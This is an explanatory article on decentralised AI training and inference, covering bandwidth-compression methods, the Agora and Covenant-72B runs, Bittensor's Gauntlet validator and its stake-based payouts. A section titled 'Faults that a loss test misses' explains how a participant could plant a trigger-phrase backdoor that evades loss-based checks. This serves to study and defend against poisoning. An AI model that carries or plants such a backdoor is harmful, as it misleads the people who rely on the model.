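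OML in its full form would also have an off switch. If a government ordered the owner to stop issuing permission codes, every downloaded copy would become useless, whereas a model protected only by fingerprints would keep working. The off switch might appeal to someone worried about misuse, but it would leave customers abroad in the same position as Fable's users in June.

### Checking a reply from a stranger's machine

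A customer of an inference network needs assurance that a stranger's computer ran the promised model and not a cheaper one. The customer may also want to hide the prompt from the computer's owner. Polosukhin proposes using a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the reply. The chip also signs a statement identifying the program it ran, and the customer checks the signature using information from the chip's maker.

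Polosukhin estimates the overhead of enclaves at a few per cent. He is an interested party, but the figure is plausible because the chip still calculates at nearly its normal speed and loses time mainly in encrypting data entering and leaving it. Customers have to trust the chip's maker and hope that the machine's owner can't break in. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a machine extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD enclaves using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A guarded data centre offers some protection against this, but on a permissionless network the attacker may own the machine and so have physical access to it.

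Another method is to have several machines answer the same request and compare their results. Using three machines triples the cost. If 10% of the network's machines were dishonest and worked together, they would hold a majority in about 2.8% of randomly chosen groups of three. Spot checks are cheaper. Repeating 5% of requests adds about 5% to the cost, and a machine that cheated on 100 requests would have only a 0.6% chance of escaping every check. The checkers must still be honest, and the penalty must be large enough to deter cheating. Because different chips round their results differently, the checkers must also accept small discrepancies, which might allow a host to substitute a slightly compressed model. Each repeated request also exposes the prompt to more strangers, unless the machines use enclaves.

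The machine could instead produce a cryptographic proof that it had done the calculation correctly with the registered weights. Customers could check the proof quickly without repeating the calculation or trusting the machine's owner or the maker of its chip. But these proofs are slow to produce. zkLLM, a research system from 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, while a modern processor can run that pass in about a second. The proof also wouldn't hide the prompt from the machine running the model.

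Splitting one model across the internet slows it down further, because each new token has to pass through every stage in turn. Long and colleagues cite an earlier system, Petals, that reached six tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a 500-token reply takes about 83 seconds. This might be acceptable for work that can run overnight, but most people would find it too slow for a conversation.

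### Doubts from within the crypto industry

Jesus Rodriguez, who founded the crypto data firm Sentora and has built and sold AI companies, told The Defiant that decentralised AI is a good idea but a poor product. In his view, its gap with the leading laboratories has widened as they have improved their training methods. Haseeb Qureshi, managing partner at the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, doubts that it makes economic sense to train or run frontier models on scattered machines, citing the slow connections between them and the expensive datasets that the laboratories own. Both men work in an industry that would benefit if the idea succeeded, which makes their doubts more persuasive.

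Qureshi expects crypto to play a smaller part, by letting people use existing open-weight models privately and cheaply, as Venice does. Galaxy Research (2026) similarly expects services that give access to models to gain more users than networks that train them. It puts the training networks "orders of magnitude behind the frontier". If they are right, decentralised AI will still depend on Moonshot, DeepSeek and other companies for its models.

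Qureshi also worries about what would happen if the advocates succeeded. He compares cheap, unrestricted frontier AI to a bazooka and says, "I don't want North Korea to have Mythos." Polosukhin objects that blocking a model controls what people may ask, when the law should deal with what they do. His objection is strong when someone wants to discuss an unpopular opinion, but weaker when someone asks for working code to break into a bank, because the reply is itself the tool. A closed developer can refuse such a request or report the customer, but on the network Polosukhin describes, nobody could read the request.

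The token of Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work, rose by about 39% in the days after the order. It then lost much of that gain, and by 18 June it was up 11% over the week. Galaxy attributes the rally largely to speculators. The prices show that traders expected more interest in decentralised AI, but they are not evidence that the networks could train or run better models than they could the week before.

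### Looking for the off switch

Galaxy, which trades crypto assets and may own some of those it writes about, concedes that the first protection against a shutdown is open weights, "which require no crypto at all". But it argues that Pluralis's design goes further because it would leave no one able to alter or revoke the model.

That was not true of the Agora run. A single Pluralis server admitted every machine and issued it a credential that soon expired, so Pluralis could exclude a participant by not renewing it. The first and last stages, which every piece of text had to pass through, ran only on Pluralis's own machines. Early in the run, the dashboard Pluralis' *Agora* showed the company operating 92% of the computing power. A court order to Pluralis would have ended the training. Avraham and colleagues say that the run "was not decentralized" and that they hope eventually to do without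 central coordination.

A network that achieved this would still depend on people and companies that a government could put pressure on.

| Point of control | What a government could force them to do | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Stop sales, or stop vouching for enclaves | Chips that people already own, without trusted enclaves |
| Hosting companies | Disconnect rented machines | Machines in homes and in other countries |
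| Websites and app stores | Remove the service that most customers use | Direct connections by skilled users |
| Token foundations | Stop paying developers | Software that people have already installed |
| Exchanges | Stop trading the token | Transfers between users on the ledger |
| People who run machines | Shut them down, under threat of fines or prosecution | Operators whom the government can't find or reach |

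Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where payments come from, shows how far such pressure can go. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in August 2022. Nobody could delete the program, so it kept running, but the code-sharing site GitHub took down its pages and Dutch authorities arrested one of its developers. A US appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, but in August 2025 a New York jury convicted another developer of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

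An AI model would be easier to stop than Tornado Cash, which is small enough to run on every computer that keeps Ethereum's ledger. A large model has to run off the ledger, on a much smaller number of expensive machines. If a government closed the cryptocurrency exchanges, the ledger would survive, but the owners of those machines might no longer be able to sell their tokens to pay for electricity, and many would probably switch the machines off even if nobody ordered them to.

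Splitting the model adds another weakness, because the network needs at least one copy of every stage. In the example with 20 stages and five copies of each, 100 machines hold the model. If half of them disappeared at random, the chance that every stage survived would be

(1 − 0.5⁵)²⁰ = 53%

A government that knew where the copies of one stage were could stop the model by seizing five machines. Because Pluralis's weights change, an old backup of the lost stage would no longer fit the neighbouring stages. To recover, the network would need backups of all 20 stages from the same moment, and anyone who could read all of those would have the complete model. If the same 100 machines each held a full copy of a published model, the government would have to find all 100 to stop it.

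## How a model is trained over the internet

When a company trains a large model in a data centre, each group of chips typically works through its own share of a batch of text and calculates how every weight should change. The groups then average these changes and apply the average to every copy of the model before any group starts the next batch. A large run repeats this exchange hundreds of thousands of times, so it needs very fast links. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, put data-centre links at about 500 gigabits per second and internet links between machines at about 200 megabits per second, which is 2,500 times slower.

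Many home connections upload more slowly still. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a calculation for a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters, on a typical consumer upload speed of 60 megabits per second:

time per exchange = 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

The factor of two allows for sending the changes and receiving the average. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which would require about 235,000 exchanges. At eight days each, they would take about 5,000 years. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, a model could have at most about 600 million parameters.

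Researchers have found several ways to reduce this traffic, and most large runs combine them.

### Many local steps between exchanges

In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, the machines complete most training steps without exchanging data. Each machine starts a round with the same copy of the model and trains it alone for a fixed number of steps. It then shares its pseudo-gradient, the total change it has made to its copy since the round began. The machines use the average of these changes to compute the weights for the next round.

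In DiLoCo, each machine takes up to 500 steps alone between exchanges with only a small loss in performance, according to Epoch AI. With 500 times fewer exchanges, the 5,000 years would become ten, which is still too long for a model of V3's size.

The cost is that the copies drift apart. Two machines working on different text may push the same weight in opposite directions, and averaging then cancels some of their work. The loss grows with the number of machines. Going from one machine to eight reduces performance about as much as dividing the training computation by 1.5, so the eight machines achieve roughly what 5.3 could achieve without the loss. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, n machines would need

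1.5^(log₈ n)

times as much computation as a centralised run to reach the same performance. That is 2.25 times for 64 machines and about six times for 10,000, which would then do the useful work of about 1,700. Epoch AI calls the figure for 10,000 machines a naive extrapolation, and it does stretch an experiment with eight machines a very long way. A network could make up for the loss by training for longer or adding more machines.

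### Fewer bits for each number

Machines usually calculate changes as 32-bit numbers, but they can round them before sending. Prime Intellect did this for INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that it trained over the internet on a trillion tokens. After every 100 local steps, the participants sent their changes as 8-bit numbers, which reduced each update from 40 gigabytes to 10.

An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, and a 4-bit number only 16, so rounding discards information. A later version of DiLoCo still worked with 4 bits. Some researchers have tried a single bit, but nobody has yet shown that this works for large models.

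Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on its Capabilities Index. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which Alibaba trained with a similar amount of computation and released around the same time, scores about the same. This suggests that training over the internet did not make INTELLECT-1 much worse. But the comparison is rough, because the Qwen model is much smaller and specialises in programming.

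### Sending the largest changes and saving the rest

A machine can send only the largest changes instead of rounding every one. SparseLoCo does this and also uses local steps and rounding. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B* how they used it to train a model with 72 billion parameters.

Let θ be the shared weights at the start of a round, θᵣ the weights of machine r after its local steps, and eᵣ the changes that the machine has saved from earlier rounds. The machine calculates:

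Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

sᵣ = Q(Top-k(β eᵣ + Δᵣ))

new eᵣ = β eᵣ + Δᵣ − sᵣ

Here Δᵣ is the pseudo-gradient. Top-k keeps the k largest values, whether positive or negative, and replaces the rest with zero. Q rounds the remaining values, and sᵣ is what the machine sends. Whatever it leaves out, including the rounding error, goes into the store for the next round. All the machines then update the shared weights in the same way:

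new θ = θ − α × average of the sᵣ

The number α controls the size of the update. Lidin and colleagues set it to 1 for most of the run and lowered it to 0.65 near the end, when progress had begun to stall. They set β to 0.95, so the saved changes fade by 5% each round.

The store prevents the method from ignoring small but steady changes. Suppose one weight needs to change by 0.3 in every round, but a value has to reach 1 to be sent. The machine would never send that change without the store. The store keeps a running total, which with β at 0.95 grows from 0.3 to 0.585, 0.856 and then 1.113, so the machine sends it in the fourth round.

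The machine also has to specify which weights it is changing. A position among all 72 billion weights would take 37 bits, more than the original number. SparseLoCo avoids this by dividing the weights into blocks of 4,096 and choosing the 64 largest changes within each block, so a position takes only 12 bits. A more efficient encoding could reduce this to about 7.4 bits, but Lidin and colleagues found that the extra processing wasn't worth it.

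### The traffic for a 72-billion-parameter model

At 32 bits per weight, a full update for a model of this size is 288 gigabytes. SparseLoCo sends 64 of every 4,096 values and uses 14 bits for each, 2 for the value and 12 for its position. The update therefore shrinks by a factor of

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

to roughly 2 gigabytes. On a 60-megabit connection, uploading it takes a little over 4 minutes instead of nearly 11 hours. The machines also take 30 local steps in each round, so they send an update one thirtieth as often. The upload works out at about nine seconds per training step.

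Each participant must also download the other participants' updates. Covenant-72B combined up to 20 updates per round, so a participant had to download as many as 19, or about 37 gigabytes. That takes ten minutes at 500 megabits per second and 83 minutes at 60 megabits per second. The downloads grow with the number of participants. With about 150, each would download more than the 288 gigabytes of one uncompressed update. A central server could combine the updates first, but the network would then depend on that server.

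| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Hardware per participant | Eight H100 chips | At least eight B200 chips |
| Local steps per round | 100 | 30 |
| Reduction in the size of an update | 4 times | 146 times |
| Time computing per round | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Reported time exchanging updates | 7 to 8 minutes | 70 seconds |

By these figures, the machines spent about 82% of their time computing in INTELLECT-1 and about 94.5% in Covenant-72B. However, the 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds that Lidin and colleagues give. At their stated upload limit of 110 megabits per second, uploading 2 gigabytes would take about 143 seconds, before any downloading. Some participants may have had faster connections, but the 94.5% is best treated as the developers' own figure.

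Epoch AI had estimated that INTELLECT-1's method could train a model eight times as large over the same connections if it used 4-bit numbers and sent only a quarter of the values. Covenant-72B came close to that size with much stronger compression, and it scored roughly as well as older models of similar size trained in data centres.

None of this compression reduces the memory each participant needs. Training a model takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the machine must hold the weights, the latest changes and running averages of earlier ones. For 72 billion weights that is more than 1.1 terabytes, while a good gaming graphics card has 24 or 32 gigabytes. Covenant-72B's participants worked over ordinary internet connections, but each needed a data-centre server.

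### Training while the data travels

Machines waste less time if they keep training while they exchange updates. A method called Streaming DiLoCo divides the weights into groups and synchronises one group at a time, while the machine keeps processing text. In INTELLECT-1, the machines trained for 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates. Doing the whole exchange during training would have shortened each round by about 16%.

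But the average is already out of date when it arrives. If a machine simply replaced its weights with the average, it would lose the training it had done in the meantime. Pluralis's Agora system therefore applies a correction:

new weight = current weight + (average − weight when the exchange began)

Suppose one of a machine's weights was 1.0 when the exchange began, and the average across the machines was 0.8. While waiting for that average, the machine trained its own weight up to 1.1. The new value is 0.9, which is the average plus the 0.1 the machine gained while waiting.

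Training without waiting for every machine works only if the updates arrive with little delay. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* that large models lose accuracy quickly once updates are more than a few steps late. Compressing the updates more heavily makes them arrive sooner, but too much compression can slow or destabilise training. Waiting for every machine avoids both problems, but limits training to the speed of the slowest connection.

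### Splitting the model between machines

Pluralis gives each machine only a few layers, which also suits participants with less memory. Each machine sends its intermediate results, called activations, to the next. The last machine compares the prediction with the correct text, and corrections then travel back along the same route. A system called SWARM trained models this way in 2023. Long, Pluralis's founder, says SWARM trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters over 200-megabit links at about half the normal speed.

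Wider models, which use more numbers to represent each token, are easier to train this way. Doubling the width doubles the data a machine sends for each token but roughly quadruples the computation. The machine therefore spends longer calculating for every bit it sends, so a slow connection delays training less.

Even so, the activations are large. In the model that Pluralis trained with Agora, each token has 5,120 numbers, and a machine processes 4,096 tokens at a time. At 32 bits per number, that makes 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis reduced this with a technique it calls Protocol Models. The model's design allows the changing part of the activations to vary in only about 51 directions out of 5,120. The sender can therefore describe it with about 51 numbers per token, and the receiver can rebuild the rest:

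sent = (X − F) U

X = sent × Uᵀ + F

Here X is the activations, F is a fixed part that both machines already have, and U is a table with 5,120 rows and about 51 columns. The message shrinks a hundredfold, to about 7 megabits, and takes about 0.03 seconds to send.

The receiver can rebuild the activations exactly, because the model never uses the other directions. This restriction leaves Agora's model with 8.6 billion trainable parameters, while an unrestricted version would have about 12 billion.

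### The Agora run

Avraham and colleagues published the results in July 2026. Over 40 days, the network trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of educational web text. In all, 330 outside machines took part, with about 60 connected at a time. More than half had an RTX 4090 or 5090, Nvidia's top gaming cards, and most of the others had professional graphics cards. Each machine also needed at least 80 gigabytes of main memory, so an ordinary gaming computer would probably not have qualified.

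Agora divided the model into seven stages. Small coordinating programs sent each piece of text through one machine per stage, gave faster machines more work and skipped any that failed. Machines holding the same stage averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps. Only Pluralis's own machines calculated the averages, because an unreliable participant could have left part of the model unaveraged for everyone.

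Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The weights a new machine downloaded were out of date by the time they arrived. The machine then spent 400 steps only receiving averages and another 100 processing text without affecting the shared weights. At about 50 seconds per step, those 500 steps took roughly seven hours, so a machine lent for an evening would have contributed almost nothing.

The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Adjusted for computing power, this was 63% of the speed that a cluster of H100 chips achieves with Llama 3.1 8B. That seems impressive for graphics cards spread across many places, although the two models are not identical. Connections faster than the minimum of 200 megabits per second didn't help. Delay mattered more, and machines with the longest delays finished about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest, though part of the difference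 came from their graphics cards.

Avraham and colleagues also compared Agora's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, with that of a similar model trained in a single cluster. Agora's loss was close to the other model's but slightly higher. The comparison run stopped after 27,000 steps, while Agora continued to 60,000 and ended with a loss of 2.41. The comparison is good evidence that unreliable machines and connections did little harm during the first 45% of Agora's run. Both models used the same compression and partial averaging, so it doesn't show how much better an uncompressed model would have been.

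In a smaller test, a model of about a billion parameters with compressed activations had almost the same loss as a centralised reference run over some 10,000 steps. This is encouraging, but results from small models don't always hold for larger ones. In other tests at that size, training slowed when fewer than about 85% of the expected machines completed the averaging, and recovered after the faulty machines were removed.

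### BlockTrain's separate objectives

Agora still has to send every piece of text forward through all seven stages and then back again. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, published in June 2026, Toth and Oprisa propose giving each part of the model its own task so that it can train without waiting for the others.

The method starts with the correct answer, represented as a list of numbers e, and adds random noise:

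noisy answer = e + σ × noise

Each block of layers receives the preceding text and a noisy answer, and learns to recover the correct answer. Some blocks train on noisier answers than others, and a larger σ means more noise. To produce an answer, the finished model starts from pure noise, which the blocks remove in turn. Machines training the same block average their changes from time to time, but exchange nothing with machines training other blocks during a round.

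The amount of noise was critical. With too little, a block could read the answer straight from its input, so it scored very well in training but failed when it had to start from pure noise.

The best result came from a model that predicted Wikipedia text one byte at a time. It had roughly 40 million parameters, about one two-hundredth as many as Agora's model, and was trained on a single graphics processor. It reached a loss of 1.36, compared with about 1.32 for a conventional model. In the largest training test over the public internet, three machines with data-centre chips completed twelve rounds, and the loss fell from 5.58 to 1.81. The test showed that the software can exchange blocks over the internet, but it was too short to give much evidence of the model's quality.

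Toth and Oprisa also report serving a model with 75.8 billion parameters across three machines. They used random weights because they were testing only how fast data could move through the blocks, so nobody has trained a BlockTrain model of that size. They say that a machine training one block needs about 500 times less memory for the optimiser, the part of the program that updates the weights, than the full model would. But splitting a model into three equal blocks should reduce that memory only about threefold.

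### Reinforcement learning with remote answers

Reinforcement learning suits slow connections much better than pre-training does, because most of the work is writing answers. Remote machines can download the current model, attempt a set of problems and send back their attempts as text. A smaller group of machines scores the attempts, updates the weights and publishes a new version.

A new version of a model with 32 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is 64 gigabytes and takes about 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits per second. A thousand answers of 10,000 tokens each come to only about 40 megabytes of text, and the remote machines don't need to send any changes to the weights.

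The remote machines can keep working with an old version of the model while the new one downloads. Training usually still works with answers from a model that is two to five versions behind. However, it requires some extra computation, because the central machines have to process each answer again with the current weights before training on it.

Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI described in December 2025 as the largest decentralised reinforcement-learning run to date. More than 800 machines took part. The system discarded a group of attempts at a problem if they all received the same score, because comparing them would teach the model nothing. The system therefore had to generate more answers, so the remote machines did four times as much computation as those updating the weights.

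Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-2 from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen team, rather than from scratch. It went back to a centralised cluster to train the larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

### Firewalls and mixed hardware

Epoch AI is optimistic that bandwidth won't limit decentralised training soon, although nobody has tested all these methods together at large scale. It also expects engineers to cope with unreliable and mismatched machines. But Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at universities, consider the practical problems unsolved at the scale needed to open training to many institutions.

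University firewalls often block incoming connections, so two laboratories may be unable to exchange model updates directly. Their graphics cards may be several generations apart and use different number formats, which can introduce errors when the machines combine their updates. A software upgrade that one laboratory needs may also disrupt unrelated research on the same cluster.

The disagreement is partly about who takes part. Each participant in Covenant-72B had eight recent data-centre chips, and Agora rejected machines below its minimum requirements. Luo and colleagues want to include institutions with older equipment and restrictive networks, and have so far tested their system on models of up to about one billion parameters. They solve the firewall problem by keeping the official copy of the model on a cloud server. Each laboratory initiates its own connection to that server.

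## How a blockchain network pays and checks the people who train a model

The universities in that project know one another, so a laboratory that sent bad updates would soon face complaints from the others. A network that pays anonymous participants lacks this protection. Some people will try to get paid without doing the work, by uploading random numbers or a copy of somebody else's update, or by registering several times and uploading the same update under each name. A few may want to ruin the model, or plant a fault in it that they can exploit later.

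Covenant-72B, which the company Covenant AI presented in March 2026, is the largest public attempt to train a model with participants who need no approval to join. Anyone with the right hardware could take part, and Bittensor, the blockchain network that pays people for AI work, rewarded them in tradable tokens. A system called Gauntlet checked what they sent. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) had introduced Gauntlet with a model of 1.2 billion parameters. The team that built Gauntlet wrote both that paper and the one on Covenant-72B.

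### One round of Gauntlet

At the start of a round, every participant has the same copy of the model, and Gauntlet assigns each one a portion of the training data. Each participant trains alone for 30 steps, which cover roughly 11.8 million tokens. It then compresses the change to its weights and uploads it to its own storage account at Cloudflare, an American internet company. Other participants can find the account through the blockchain.

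A validator then scores the uploads. It begins with checks that need little computation, such as whether an update arrived on time and in the right format. In the 2025 version, participants also sent two numbers from each table of weights, which the validator used to check whether their copies of the model had drifted from its own. Each failure multiplied part of a participant's score by 0.75, so four failures in a row cut that part to about 32% of its earlier value.

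The main test measures whether the update makes the model better. The validator applies the update Δ to its own copy of the weights θ, at a reduced strength β, and measures the loss L on a random sample of training text D before and after:

score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the update scores 0.002. An update made of random numbers would normally raise the loss and score below zero. The validator only has to run the model on small samples, which takes far less computation than repeating the participant's training. It still can't test everyone in every round. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, it tested five participants at a time.

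A copied update would pass this test, because the original was useful. The validator therefore compares the improvement on the data it assigned to that participant with the improvement on other data. A model usually improves most on text it has just trained on, so an honest participant should do better on its own portion. The validator keeps a running record, μ:

new μ = γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(improvement on assigned data − improvement on other data)

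The sign is +1 or −1, and γ controls how slowly the record changes. If an honest participant's own data gives the better result in 80% of tests, μ settles around 0.6. For someone who copies an update trained on another person's data, each test is close to a coin toss, so μ stays near zero.

This comparison might miss a more careful cheat. Somebody with two accounts could train one update on half of each account's data and upload it from both. Each account's update would still do slightly better on that account's data, but the difference would be smaller and harder to distinguish from chance.

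The scores vary a lot from round to round, so Gauntlet uses only their order. After each round, it updates long-term ratings with OpenSkill, a system for ranking players in multiplayer games. It then multiplies each participant's rating by μ, so a participant who copies gains almost nothing from a high rating.

The validator selects at most 20 of the best-scoring updates, and every participant downloads and averages them. According to Lidin and colleagues, an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in the Covenant-72B run and the validator used 16.9, leaving out about three in ten. Before averaging, the system scales the updates relative to their median size so that one participant can't dominate the average by multiplying its numbers by a thousand.

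The scores also determine the pay. In the 2025 version, the formula was:

share of the reward = (score − lowest score)² ÷ the sum of these squares for all participants

Suppose three participants score 4, 2 and 1 points above the lowest scorer. The network squares these margins to divide the reward, so the three receive 76%, 19% and 5%, and the lowest scorer gets nothing. Squaring encourages people to combine their machines. If ten machines working together scored ten times as high as one, they would earn ten times as much as they would by registering separately. The network then has fewer updates to exchange, but people with little hardware earn very little.

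### The result, and what it is compared with

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which guessing would score about 25%. That is slightly higher than the score of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre. Llama 2 70B scored higher on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short description.

| | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B | LLM360 K2 | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche Consilience |
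|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Internet, open to anyone | Data centre | Data centre | Internet, approved participants | Internet, approved participants |
| Parameters | 72 billion | 70 billion | 65 billion | 10 billion | 40 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| MMLU | 67.1% | 65.6% | 65.5% | 32.7% | 24.2% |
| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 84.3% | 82.9% | 70.3% | 63.7% |

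Covenant-72B took a little over half as much computation to train as Llama 2 70B, by the usual rule of thumb. But Llama 2 dates from July 2023, and Covenant AI could train on web text that other researchers had since filtered more carefully. Covenant AI also finished the training with about 14 billion tokens of better material, including instructions, mathematics and code. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't control for such differences. Their result is good evidence that open participation doesn't have to ruin a model, but weaker evidence that training over the internet doesn't reduce quality. A stronger test would be to train the same design on the same data in one cluster.

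Covenant-72B was trained with about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, so its large lead is also weak evidence about whether it is better to let anyone join.

Open-weight models had moved well past this level before Covenant-72B appeared. In September 2024, Alibaba reported an MMLU score of 86.1% for Qwen2.5-72B, which is the same size, though it included five sample questions in each prompt, which usually helps a little. The largest Chinese training runs of 2026 used about 40 times as much computation as Covenant-72B. Jack Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it is "a bit old fashioned in 2026". His view is consistent with the scores, although he co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models.

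### What Covenant AI still controlled

Covenant AI chose the model's design and its training data. When fewer people took part than it had expected, the team changed the plan during the run, holding the size of the training steps constant for a while so that the model could reach the planned number of tokens. After the main run, the team fine-tuned the chat version without the network. Participants who disliked these decisions could leave, but they could not vote on them through Gauntlet.

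The validator decided whose work counted. Bittensor allows several validators, but in the 2025 version of Gauntlet the one with the largest stake (tokens it had put at risk) supplied the list of chosen participants and the official copy of the model. All the updates passed through Cloudflare. This avoided the firewall problems that universities have, but the training could have stopped if Cloudflare had an outage or closed the accounts.

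The hardware requirement also kept most people out. Each participant needed at least eight B200 processors, which would cost about $770 a day to rent at an assumed $4 an hour each. At least 70 registered places on the network contributed to the model. Lidin and colleagues treat this as a minimum because a place can change hands, but one person could also have held several places, so there might have been fewer than 70 people.

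Covenant AI gave up control of the trained model by publishing its weights, including versions saved during training, under the permissive Apache licence. Others can therefore continue training it without the company or the blockchain.

### Faults that a loss test misses

A participant can plant a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally except when a prompt contains a particular phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) warns that ordinary evaluations can fail to detect backdoors because the bad behaviour appears only under specific conditions.

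Gauntlet's loss test has the same weakness. If the trigger phrase appears in one of every million passages, and the backdoor raises the loss on such a passage by 5, the average loss rises by 0.000005, which is too little to notice. A validator that tested 1,000 random passages would have a 0.1% chance of seeing the trigger. Comparing assigned data with other data wouldn't help either, since the attacker could train on the assigned data and add some poisoned examples. Scaling the updates prevents a single huge change, but an attacker could make small changes over thousands of rounds.

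The other participants' updates would dilute the attack, and compression might remove part of it, but dilution did not stop a backdoor from spreading in a related setting. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a simulation in which 16 participants, one of them an attacker, fine-tuned a Llama 2 model and exchanged their changes with their neighbours. For the first twelve rounds the backdoor had almost no effect on the worst-affected honest participant, and then its success rate climbed sharply. A leading detection method, adapted to this setting, rejected more than a third of the honest updates and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. The researchers were promoting their own detector, and fine-tuning between neighbours differs from pre-training under a validator, but their figures suggest that a network could lose a lot of honest work and still let some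 attacks through.

Checking the training record may not be enough. *PoTS* (2025) reports that an earlier method, which searched weight updates and loss patterns for unauthorised data, failed to find backdoors. A validator could instead repeat some participants' training exactly and compare the results, but this would take much more computation and require everyone to follow the same procedure. Gauntlet deliberately lets participants vary their methods, for example by training on more data than the minimum, so that it can reward those who find improvements.

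There is no evidence that anybody planted a backdoor in Covenant-72B. But Lidin and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper that Gauntlet remains vulnerable to malicious participants whom its tests don't detect. Anyone who uses the model for sensitive work should probably treat it with the same caution as any other download from strangers. People who download a model from a single company face this risk too, but they know which company is responsible for the model.

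### How Bittensor distributes money and votes

Bittensor consists of separate markets called subnets, each with its own task and scoring rules. Covenant-72B was trained on subnet 3. The network continually creates new tokens, called TAO, to pay for the work. Within a subnet, 41% of the reward goes to the people who do the task, 41% to the validators and their backers, and 18% to the subnet's owner.

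Bittensor combines validators' scores by taking their median, weighted by stake, and reducing scores far above it. If validators with most of the stake think a participant deserves 10% of the reward and a small validator says 50%, the system reduces the 50% to 10%. Validators also earn more when they agree with the majority. These rules make it difficult for one dishonest validator to overpay a friend, but they also give a validator a reason to agree with the others when it alone has noticed a problem, such as signs of a backdoor.

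Control over the scores therefore depends on who owns the stake. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) examined records of more than 121,000 wallets (blockchain accounts) in 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake and received about 24% of the rewards. In over half the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets could together have formed a majority. Stake was less concentrated in subnets that were older or had more wallets.

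Among the people doing the work, rewards correlated more strongly with stake (about 0.5 to 0.8, where 1 is a perfect correlation) than with performance (0.1 to 0.3). This doesn't prove that the system paid people for holding more tokens, since someone who earned a lot by working well could have kept the tokens as stake. The performance measure is also imperfect, because it reflects how much validators trusted a participant and doesn't directly test their work.

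Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI project, so they may have an interest in finding faults with Bittensor. Their data is public, though, and the concentration is too extreme for modest errors to explain. They suggest capping how much of any one wallet's stake counts. A rich holder could probably get round this by opening more wallets, unless the network also checked identities.

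Their data stops just before Bittensor changed how it divides new tokens between subnets. Since November 2025, a subnet's share has depended on how much TAO people have recently staked on it, minus what they have withdrawn. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) values the new tokens at about $1.2 million a day across 128 subnets and points out that the rule is self-reinforcing, because subnets that attract more money receive more rewards, which then attract more money.

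An average subnet would get roughly $9,400 a day, of which about $3,800 would go to the people doing the work. At the assumed rental price, eight B200 processors for each of 17 participants would cost about $13,000 a day. Training a model the size of Covenant-72B therefore requires a subnet that investors like much more than average, or participants who have cheaper hardware or expect the token to rise. Bittensor pays by creating new tokens, so it can fund training before the model has customers. Existing holders bear the cost because their tokens become a smaller share of the total.

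### Covenant AI's departure

Covenant AI no longer builds on Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, announced its departure on 9 April 2026, about a month after it presented the model. He accused Jacob Steeves, who co-founded Bittensor and co-wrote the 2025 Gauntlet paper, of controlling a network that no one was supposed to control. "It is decentralization theatre," he wrote in the statement, which is quoted in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026).

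Dare said that Steeves had suspended the token rewards to Covenant AI's subnets, removed its power to moderate its own discussion channels and shut down parts of its infrastructure. He also accused Steeves of selling tokens conspicuously during the dispute to pressure the company. Steeves replied the next day that he had no ability to suspend rewards, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his holdings in the subnets because they weren't running, and that the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts, which Steeves called honest criticism, and said he didn't understand the complaint about infrastructure.

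The two accounts of the rewards are partly compatible. Under the November rule, anyone who sells a large holding in a subnet reduces its share of new tokens, and Steeves accepted that his sales had this effect. He could therefore have cut Covenant AI's income without any special power. Subnet 3 had also been destroying 95% to 100% of its workers' rewards between training runs. Before the break, TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* explained this as a way to avoid paying people when there was no full model to train. Whatever Steeves intended, the rule still lets wealthy holders punish a team they disagree with.

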